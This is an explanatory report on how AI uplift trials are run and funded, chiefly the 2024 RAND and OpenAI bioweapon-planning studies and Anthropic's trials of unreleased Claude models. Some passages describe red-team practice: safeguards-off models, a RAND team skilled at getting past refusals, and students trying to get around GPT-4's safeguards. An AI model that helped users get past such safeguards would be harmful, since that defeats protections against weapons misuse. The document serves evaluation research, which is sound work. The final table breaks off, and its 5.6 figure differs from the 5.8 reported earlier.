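# Independently funded and developer-run trials of AI uplift: which are credible, and why

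## What an uplift trial measures and who can influence it

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. This improvement is called uplift. Researchers give the system to one group, withhold it from a control group and compare the results. Such trials have two main uses. Some test whether a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, would help someone with little training do serious harm, for example with a biological weapon. Others test whether AI makes workers faster, most often programmers.

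The results matter outside research. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, have tied their risk thresholds to evaluations, and that laws in New York and California require safety tests to be publicly reported. These developers also run many of the trials. In a developer-run trial, the company that makes or sells the AI designs or directs the study, even if contractors recruit the participants or grade the work. An independently funded trial gets its money from other sources, and a jointly funded trial gets money from both AI companies and philanthropy.

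The word "uplift" causes some confusion. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help given to people with bad intentions, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. RAND's definition is broad enough to cover both weapons and programming, but it refers only to gains, and a trial may find that AI slowed people down.

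### How a trial works

Researchers first recruit participants. They cannot enrol actual terrorists in misuse trials, so they use students, professionals or hired testers as stand-ins. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon staff and the firm Nemesys Insights on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For the biological part, the researchers wanted people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. If the people who sign up differ systematically from the people of interest, this selection effect distorts the result. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that complete newcomers to generative AI would probably show little uplift because they do not know how to use it.

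Researchers then randomly choose which participants get the AI. With enough participants, this spreads talent and prior knowledge about evenly across the groups, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI.

Uplift is always measured relative to a control group, which usually works with the internet but no AI. Amazon's controls had a traditional search engine, and in an example from the same interviews, a programmer without GitHub's Copilot assistant still has older autocomplete tools. Controls can also cheat by opening a chatbot on a phone, and each one who does so shrinks the measured effect. This is less of a problem in drug trials, because patients cannot easily obtain the drug elsewhere.

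Both groups then attempt the same task, such as a laboratory procedure, a written plan or a piece of software. The task has to be narrow enough to finish and score, so a trial that finds no uplift on one route to a weapon leaves the other routes untested.

The final steps are grading the work and comparing the groups. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how they work, but researchers can keep graders from knowing which group each participant was in. In Amazon's trial, subject experts scored plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing who had used the model. One group planned with the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. The researchers included the third group to separate help in writing a plan from help in improving one.

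### The arithmetic, and the trouble with ten people

Suppose twenty novices attempt a laboratory task, ten with a chatbot and ten, the control group, with only the internet. Six people in the AI group succeed, and three in the control group do. The risk ratio is the AI group's success rate divided by the control group's. Here it is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The difference in success rates is 30 percentage points.

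Readers need both numbers. A rise from 1% to 2% also has a risk ratio of 2, but it means one extra success per hundred people instead of thirty. If nobody in the control group succeeds, which can easily happen when the task is hard, the ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

The usual way to estimate the uncertainty uses the logarithm of the risk ratio, whose standard error in this example is √(1/6 − 1/10 + 1/3 − 1/10), about 0.55. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The table compares this interval with the one for a trial ten times as large with the same success rates.

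| People per group | Successes, AI and control | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 and 3 | 2.0 (0.68 to 5.85) | 30 (−12 to 72) |
| 100 | 60 and 30 | 2.0 (1.42 to 2.81) | 30 (17 to 43) |

With ten people per group, the result is compatible with the chatbot making success anywhere from a third less likely to almost six times as likely. The approximation behind this range is crude for such small groups, but a separate calculation also shows that chance could explain the result. If the chatbot made no difference and the same nine people would have succeeded in either group, randomly splitting the twenty into two groups of ten would still produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time.

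A trial like this is underpowered, meaning it has too few participants, or too few successes, to detect an effect that matters. Real trials have been this small. A July 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists a weapons-planning trial by Anthropic with groups of 8 to 10. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, calculated beforehand that it needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a more than twofold rise in success, from 18.8% to 40.4%, and detecting a smaller rise would take larger groups.

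Some researchers reject statistical power as a goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs a single answer. It favours a detailed description of how people used the AI. This is a reasonable defence of small pilots as a way to learn where novices get stuck, but it does not support a company that cites a small trial as a reason to release a model, since a release is a go/no-go decision.

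### Two uses, opposite incentives

A developer testing its model for misuse has an interest in finding a small effect, because it can then avoid extra safeguards, delay and alarm. If it is testing a coding assistant, it would rather find a large effect that it can quote to customers.

A misuse trial can find little uplift, which suits the developer, without anyone falsifying data. Short sessions, inexperienced chatbot users, a model that refuses many questions and control participants who cheat all reduce the measured effect. Small groups make any remaining effect hard to distinguish from chance, and a hurried reader may take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference".

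In programming, the measured effect of AI depends heavily on the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity. The average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure differed reliably from zero. The studies are few, so the exact values could change. Still, a vendor that tests programmers on a short, self-contained exercise can expect to report a larger effect than one that follows engineers through months of ordinary work.

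Developers have mixed incentives in misuse trials, because a finding of danger can also advertise a model's power. Investors and customers can infer that a model that helps a beginner plan an attack must be good at explaining difficult science. A company with a reputation for caution may gain further from publishing bad news about its own product. In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues reported the less convenient answer for the developer, finding material uplift in the radiological domain, though not in the other three. That result counts somewhat in the trial's favour, but it does not show that Amazon had nothing to gain from it.

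### Five questions for every trial

Pressure can affect a trial at several points, so a single label such as "independent" leaves out too much. Asking five questions about each trial gives a better picture.

1. Who paid? A funder can decide which question researchers study at all, and whether they get another grant or contract. Payment in kind counts too. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for the protocols of medical trials, includes free drugs, equipment and services under indirect financial support, and free access to a model is the obvious counterpart.

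2. Who ran it? The people who design a trial choose the participants, the control condition, the task, the time limit and the group size, and each of these can raise or lower the result.

3. Who supplied the model, and in what version? For misuse trials a developer may provide a safeguards-off model, with its refusals or safety filters reduced or disabled. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that tests of a model with its safeguards in place can make it look less dangerous than it would be once users found a way around them. Versions can also change during a trial. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse far more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

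4. Who graded and analysed the results? Outside graders who do not know the groups protect the scores. They do not protect the analysis, where someone can still pick the most agreeable of several outcomes. Pre-registration, a public record of the design and main outcome made before anyone sees the data, limits that freedom.

5. Who controlled publication? Publication control is the power to approve, edit, delay or withhold results. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the researchers did not expect to publish three, for proprietary or security reasons.

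Published results may not answer all five. Developers often report misuse trials in a system card, the document that describes a new model's capabilities and safety tests. An expert in the same interviews complained of being unable to tell from system cards what participants had done: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

### What medicine has measured about sponsors

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies to produce results or conclusions that favour their funders. The best measurements of it come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies more often found that the product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). They also more often reached favourable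 overall conclusions, with a risk ratio of 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

The first ratio means that if 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would.

Ordinary quality checks did not explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how studies randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and the company studies were more often satisfactory on blinding. So a well-executed trial can still favour its sponsor, perhaps through the choice of comparison or question. The conclusions of company studies also matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83), which is a reason to read a sponsored trial's numbers before its summary. A separate Cochrane review found that systematic reviews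 whose authors had financial conflicts of interest reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as other reviews (1.98, with an interval of 1.26 to 3.11). It found no evidence that their results differed, but only two studies compared results.

These figures apply better to some AI trials than to others. A coding trial is like a test of whether a drug works, because the sponsor hopes for a large effect. The medical evidence is strongest for tests of this kind. A misuse trial is more like a test of a drug's side effects, because the sponsor hopes for a small effect. For side effects, Lundh and colleagues had only four papers, which gave a ratio of 1.37 with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, and they rated this evidence very low in quality. Medicine therefore offers little quantitative guidance on misuse trials, which matter most for safety.

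There seems to be no equivalent figure for AI research. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined 45 studies into an average gain of about 17% and found signs of publication bias, but they did not code who funded each study. Maier and colleagues tested six possible explanations for differing results, none of them funding. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) suggests that positive results are more likely to be published when a tool vendor did the study. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, did examine funding, but counted citations rather than checking whether findings favoured the funder.

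This evidence justifies closer scrutiny of company trials, but it does not show that any particular trial is biased. In the example above, 50 of the 64 favourable company studies would have come out favourable under any sponsor. Companies may also choose to test products they have good reason to think will work, which would raise the ratio without any bias in the trials. The link between industry ties and conclusions also varies by field. *The Influence of Industry Affiliation on Randomized Controlled Trials of Platelet-Rich Plasma*, on an injection for arthritic knees, found no such link, although earlier work on spine surgery had found a strong one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting medical trials, defines a conflict of interest as a risk of undue influence and says it does not indicate actual wrongdoing.

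### The philanthropic funders

Philanthropy provides much of the money for trials outside the companies. A leading donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It issued a call for studies of the real-world effects of language models, which tests of models alone cannot determine. Other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, all of which support METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and accepts no money from AI companies.

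Donors can also have a stake in the result. Some fund this research because they already think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and a finding of large misuse uplift would vindicate their earlier grants and strengthen the case for more. Researchers who hope for renewed funding can tell which result these donors would prefer. A donor may also hold shares in an AI company. Critics have already accused philanthropists of steering biosecurity research in this way. The medical figures cannot show whether they are right, because Lundh and colleagues compared companies with all other sponsors combined, which would hide any bias specific to charitable funders.

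## OpenAI's and RAND's bioweapon-planning studies of 2024

In the last week of January 2024, RAND, a nonprofit research institute, and OpenAI each published a study of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. OpenAI tested its own model, GPT-4. Both studies compared people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference.

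These were the first prominent studies to make this comparison, and government reports later cited both. They tested models from 2023 that newer systems have long since overtaken, so the results are a poor guide to present risk. The arguments about the studies remain more relevant. Critics accused OpenAI of understating a danger in its own product, while others suspected that RAND's donors wanted such dangers exaggerated.

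### RAND's teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, played malicious groups in teams of three. The main comparison involved 12 teams and four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and "LLM A", and a third had the internet and "LLM B". RAND did not name the models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an attack plan.

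Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored the plans again. Each plan's overall "viability" was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). This penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one that scores 3 and 3 gets 3. Two of the judges worked for RAND and two for Gryphon. Mouton and colleagues do not say whether the judges knew which teams had used a model.

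Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and internet-only teams averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher and those with LLM B scored 0.56 lower, and chance could easily explain both gaps. No team wrote a plan the judges considered satisfactory.

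Only four teams worked without a model, so the estimate is imprecise. The published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1.2 to +0.8 points, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect only changes of about one point or more. Even at the top of the interval, the average plan with a model would score about 4.3, and a 4 on RAND's scale means a plan has multiple flaws. The data therefore support the conclusion that these models did not bring the average plan close to workable, but they do not rule out modest help. RAND went further, concluding that attack planning "currently lies beyond their capability frontier".

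The models' safeguards are another reason for caution. Participants used models available in the summer of 2023, with their safeguards in place. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to search engines. LLM B gave more information, but its users had to coax answers out of it and then check them. The exercise therefore tested what an ordinary user could get from the models at the time and did not show what the models could do without safeguards.

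When RAND saw teams struggling with refusals, it added one whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards. This team's plan scored 5.24, the highest of any, but that is thin evidence that refusals had hidden the models' real usefulness. Only four experts scored the plan, and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would put the team behind the best of the original twelve, which scored 5.11. Judging by the chat logs, the added team owed its biology score mainly to careful reading of scientific papers.

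RAND also gave models to two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and these teams produced the worst and third-worst plans of the 15. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's membership affected its score more than access to a model did. This is a serious problem in a trial with 12 teams, because one unusually able or weak team can shift its group's average. For example, the internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise.

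### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each participant worked alone on five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours.

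Gryphon Scientific, which had worked with RAND, designed the tasks and marking scheme for OpenAI's trial. It also supplied the main grader, who did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with an automated grader. OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper, and the company published it. The trial was therefore developer-run, though outsiders did much of the work. Because Gryphon helped design both studies, they were also less separate than the labels "company" and "outside" suggest.

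The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4, an early safeguards-off model that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students used the standard version. For each group, the table shows how much higher the average score was with GPT-4 than without it.

| Measure, scored out of 10 | Experts with research-only GPT-4 | Students with standard GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
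| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

Readers cannot tell from these figures whether experts benefit more from AI than students do, because the two groups used different versions of the model. OpenAI saw students spend considerable time trying to get around the safeguards. By one rough count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. Anthropic and others later avoided this problem by running trials with the models' safeguards turned off.

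OpenAI found no clear differences in how original the answers were, how long people took or how difficult they found the tasks. It also cautioned that the completeness scores might partly measure length. A chatbot writes long, detailed answers, while someone searching the web may leave out details they found.

### Did OpenAI's statistics hide an effect?

OpenAI ran a separate one-sided t-test for each measure, task and group of participants to check whether the average was higher with GPT-4 than without it. Running many tests produces some positive results by luck, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 possible comparisons. Correcting for all of them lowers the threshold to 0.1%, and correcting for the ten accuracy comparisons alone lowers it to 0.5%. None of the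 differences was significant at OpenAI's corrected threshold. None was significant under the Mann-Whitney test either, which compares ranks instead of averages.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, objected that this was the wrong analysis. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with a single test of total accuracy. He thought the mistake was probably unintentional, but that it led OpenAI to understate the risk.

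OpenAI concedes his main point in a footnote, which says the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had tested only that and made no correction. The correction made a large practical difference. With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 0.47 standard deviations. The required gap rises to about 0.76 at the 0.5% level and 0.92 at the 0.1% level, so a moderate improvement could easily pass the first threshold and fail the others.

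The right test depends on the question. To find out which of the five tasks GPT-4 helps with, researchers should correct for having looked at all five, but to find out whether it helps at all, they can add up the scores and run one test. Marcus is right that the public cared mostly about the second question. But the footnote gives no p-value, and a one-sided test at 5% is a lenient standard, so the result may have passed only narrowly. OpenAI's paper also mentions no pre-registration. If OpenAI had publicly named total accuracy as its main outcome in advance, there would have been little to argue about. Marcus called for a larger follow-up with a single pre-registered test.

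Some of his other evidence is weaker. He pointed out that more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it on each of the five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. The comparison fails because the same people did all five tasks. If the better biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to score higher on every task.

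Marcus also noted that on one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, against 1 of 25 without it. This gives a risk ratio of 4, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 33. If GPT-4 made no difference, random assignment would put at least four of the five successful experts in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus picked this task after seeing the results for several, a kind of selection that corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to discourage. He presented the fourfold figure as a reason for more research, and it is strong enough evidence for that.

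The cut-off for a high score in these comparisons was 8 out of 10, which OpenAI had chosen as a level of increased concern. Marcus called this cut-off arbitrary and said that cut-offs discard information. He is right, since an improvement from 4 to 7 counts as no improvement. However, OpenAI also published the average scores and tried other cut-offs in an appendix. At 7 and at 8, access to GPT-4 raised the number of high-scoring answers from experts by an amount OpenAI called moderately large, though still not significant.

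OpenAI disclosed most of these limits. It wrote that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects, and that its students were older and better educated than it had intended. GPT-4 had no web browsing or data-analysis tools, and some people in the GPT-4 group never used it. Participants worked alone for a few hours, while real attackers could work together for as long as they liked. However, only two of the 100 participants failed to finish in time. Most of these conditions would tend to reduce the measured uplift. But the tasks tested only whether people could find and write down information, and OpenAI stressed that someone who did well on paper might still fail in the laboratory.

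OpenAI also argued that safety researchers should worry more about missing real effects than about false alarms, because a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. Yet its own analysis used a Bonferroni correction, which reduces false alarms but makes missed effects more likely. OpenAI partly allowed for this by concluding that the research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", despite the lack of significance. But in its opening summary, it described the uplift as "at most" mild, an upper limit that a trial able to detect only very large effects cannot establish.

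Many readers found OpenAI's study reassuring. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, titled its account *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and described the added risk as negligible. Others were suspicious, and Semafor relayed a suggestion from the technology site Gizmodo that OpenAI wanted to calm policymakers. But OpenAI published the scores and the footnote that Marcus used to build his case, which suggests it was not trying to hide an effect.

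Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both organisations had overstated their results, because planning an attack or finding information about one is only part of carrying it out. He also argued that a company that tests its own model will always face suspicion, while outside researchers may not be able to get unreleased or modified versions. In these two studies, only OpenAI could give participants a GPT-4 that did not refuse. RAND depended on companies too, and Mouton and colleagues thank "AI laboratories and industry partners" for secure access to the models.

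### Who paid for RAND's study?

RAND faced the opposite suspicion, that its funders wanted it to find danger. In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million that April for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. Politico linked him and Open Philanthropy to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and focuses heavily on threats to human survival. Critics told Politico that this money was drawing lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and the loss of privacy.

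Critics also saw a commercial motive. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, had invested in the AI company Anthropic, and Matheny sat on the trust that helps govern it. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that fear of AI could lead to licensing rules that only a few large companies could meet.

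In December 2023, Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* described growing concern inside RAND and reported that the institute had influenced President Biden's executive order on AI. A letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website later challenged RAND over its role in drafting the order and its ties to technology companies that stood to benefit. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a biosecurity researcher called the spread of this funding "an epic infiltration" and asked for anonymity to avoid trouble with funders linked to effective altruism. One anonymous remark cannot show that donors distort research, but it suggests that at least one person in the field thought open criticism was risky, which would make such distortion harder to detect.

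RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis, and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organisation also funded people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. He denied a financial motive and argued that regulating the most advanced models would burden the largest companies and help their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropic work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

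The public record does not show that Open Philanthropy paid for the 2024 study. Mouton and colleagues attribute the funding to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and name no donor. Open Philanthropy's grants could have been among those gifts, especially as Matheny could spend them as he chose, but Politico did not connect them to this project. The connection through people is firmer. In the acknowledgements, they thank Matheny for emphasising the importance of RAND's research on AI and biological risks, and Jeff Alstott for overseeing the group of projects to which the study belonged. Politico described Alstott as a well-known effective altruist and reported that he had privately circulated a proposal for licensing advanced AI in the same month as the first grant. It is fair to say that people close to Open Philanthropy's concerns supervised the work.

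Critics also had a scientific complaint. Several papers in 2023 had reported that chatbots would give out worrying biological information. One of the best known, *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?*, came from Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Without a comparison group using only the internet, such papers could not show that a chatbot added anything to a search engine. OpenAI made the same point in explaining its own design. RAND's exercise had made the comparison, and OpenAI named it as the only earlier study it knew of that had. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument is correct regardless of who funded the papers.

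### A result that did not suit the donors

RAND reported that the AI models made no measurable difference to bioweapon planning and that their most troubling answers generally repeated what was already online. This would have disappointed any RAND donors who wanted evidence that AI makes bioweapons easier to build. Mouton and colleagues cited Raji, one of the main critics of the Open Philanthropy network in Politico's coverage, for her remark that people could find such material on Google. RAND also announced the result in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). The trade site DailyAI found it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan, but also quoted Mouton's warning that future models might be able to help.

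Any mistakes RAND made also favored a reassuring result. It drew a firm conclusion from 12 teams and tested models that refused many questions. If RAND had been determined to find danger, it could have looked for a model without safeguards or emphasized the 5.24 scored by its team of safeguard specialists. This is good evidence that donors did not dictate the finding, but weaker evidence against subtler influence, such as on the decision to study bioweapons at all. RAND's call for larger studies would also suit researchers and donors whatever the result.

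Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, suggest that AI companies' incentives are a reason to trust outside bodies such as RAND more. Yet in January 2024 OpenAI published more worrying numbers than RAND, the opposite of what anyone judging the studies by their funders alone would have expected. The most likely reason is the studies' design. OpenAI's experts had a model that did not refuse, and 50 individuals give a steadier average than RAND's 12 teams.

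RAND later published a much more alarming paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users towards building biological weapons. Models had improved a great deal in the meantime, and OpenAI's position had shifted in the same direction, so RAND's change of tone does not necessarily reflect its donors' influence. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's "high" risk level for biology.

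## Anthropic's uplift trials on its own unreleased models

Anthropic had acted on the same worry as OpenAI a month earlier. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. One reason was a trial in which people who used Opus 4 wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 covers the trial in about a page.

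Anthropic has since run more trials of this kind, using versions of its models that do not refuse dangerous requests. These trials are developer-run because Anthropic supplies the model, decides what result would count as alarming and chooses what to publish. Outside experts grade the work.

### The planning trial of May 2025

Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other participants could also use Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with safeguards removed, including the models' research tools and extended reasoning mode. Anthropic hired the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, and describes them as novices. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme.

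The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divides each AI group's average by the control group's and reports an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. These are ratios of average scores, not success rates. No participant succeeded, since every plan contained what Anthropic calls critical failures.

The design avoided some problems of the 2024 studies. The models did not refuse requests, unlike those in RAND's exercise, and participants had two days instead of the five hours OpenAI allowed. Anthropic also compared one total score per person, so it did not need the correction that Marcus criticised in OpenAI's analysis. However, OpenAI had larger groups, with 25 people in each. Anthropic calls its trial "controlled" but does not mention random assignment or say whether Deloitte's graders knew which participants had used Claude.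 The Sonnet 4 group also used an early version of that model, which Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the released version.

### What nine people per group can establish

Anthropic reports averages of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group, but doesn't define the ± figures. They could be 95% margins of error, standard errors (the uncertainty in an average) or standard deviations (the spread among participants). The table shows what each reading would imply, assuming nine people per group.

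| Meaning of "± 13%" | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio of scores (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% margin of error | 38 (20 to 56) | 2.5 (1.4 to 4.4) |
| Standard error | 38 (2 to 74) | 2.5 (0.8 to 7.6) |
| Standard deviation | 38 (26 to 50) | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.6) |

These approximations are rough for such small groups, which is why only one of the two columns in the middle row includes the possibility that Opus 4 made no difference. On the other two readings, Opus 4 clearly helped. The effect was apparently large enough for a trial this small to detect.

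The size of the effect is harder to measure, but it mattered because Anthropic had set numerical thresholds. Its analysis of possible attacks suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's 2.53 fell in the acceptable range, but every interval in the table extends above 2.8. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, a difference that one person scoring about 23 points lower would make in a group of nine.

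The upper threshold, an uplift of 5, may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, pointed out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the highest possible uplift in this trial was 4, however dangerous the model was. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so the threshold may have made sense on the scale it used.

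### How the result affected the release

At the time, Anthropic sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL) under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of mass harm. For Opus 4, these included tighter security and automated filters that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous biological content.

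Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It said the trial result was too close to rule this out. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, the level of Anthropic's earlier models.

Some, but not all, of the other tests supported the planning trial's result. Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4 for three days and found substantially greater risk in some parts of the process. Opus 4 also scored 0.83 on an automated virology task, above Anthropic's 0.8 threshold for concern, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55. But Opus 4 beat human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was 27. Anthropic's own staff decided how much weight to give the planning trial alongside these mixed results.

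Anthropic controlled nearly every step, from setting the threshold to making the final decision. It wrote the policy and derived the 2.8 figure. Its Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote a report, which another internal team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, then made the final decision. Anthropic's board and the trust that helps govern the company also received the results. Deloitte was the main outsider in the planning trial, but it was not a detached observer because it also questioned the models and helped write other tests for Anthropic.

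A company that tests its own models can choose a convenient threshold, or decide afterwards how much a result close to the threshold matters. With Opus 4, Anthropic used that freedom to be more cautious than its trial results required.

### From novices to biologists with doctorates

By the time it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic had changed what its uplift trials tested. ASL-3 safeguards were already in place, so another trial with novices could not have led to stricter ones. The next threshold, ASL-4, concerned models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 no longer lists the planning trial and instead reports one in which biologists with doctorates wrote a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task.

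Deloitte designed this trial and its marking scheme. Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 out of 1 on average, 1.97 times the internet-only group's average, and made an average of 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important warning sign. The results crossed neither threshold, but the ratio was very close. It implies that the internet-only group averaged about 0.339, and an average of 0.334 would have brought the ratio to 2. That group had only 11 people, so one of them scoring 0.05 to 0.06 lower would have been enough.

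Anthropic responded differently to the two near misses. Opus 4's uplift was about 90% of the 2.8 threshold, which Anthropic judged close enough to apply ASL-3 safeguards. Opus 4.5's was 98.5% of the threshold of 2, but Anthropic did not apply ASL-4 safeguards. It considered the second threshold highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and it also relied on other tests. It admitted that ruling out the higher danger level was "less clear" than it would have liked. Anthropic did not base either decision on the uplift figure alone.

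Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) described a repeat of the virology trial and a new trial with 20 molecular biologists with doctorates. In the new trial, participants had up to 20 hours over three days to propose original biological research. Those with Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider the result alarming only if some participants succeeded fully and the groups differed significantly.

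Anthropic published the sizes of the virology groups two months later, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had not made generally available. The table shows results for all three models. The same six people were the controls for the last two models, and every participant had 16 hours of working time.

| Model | People with the model | Control group | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
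|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 5.6 |
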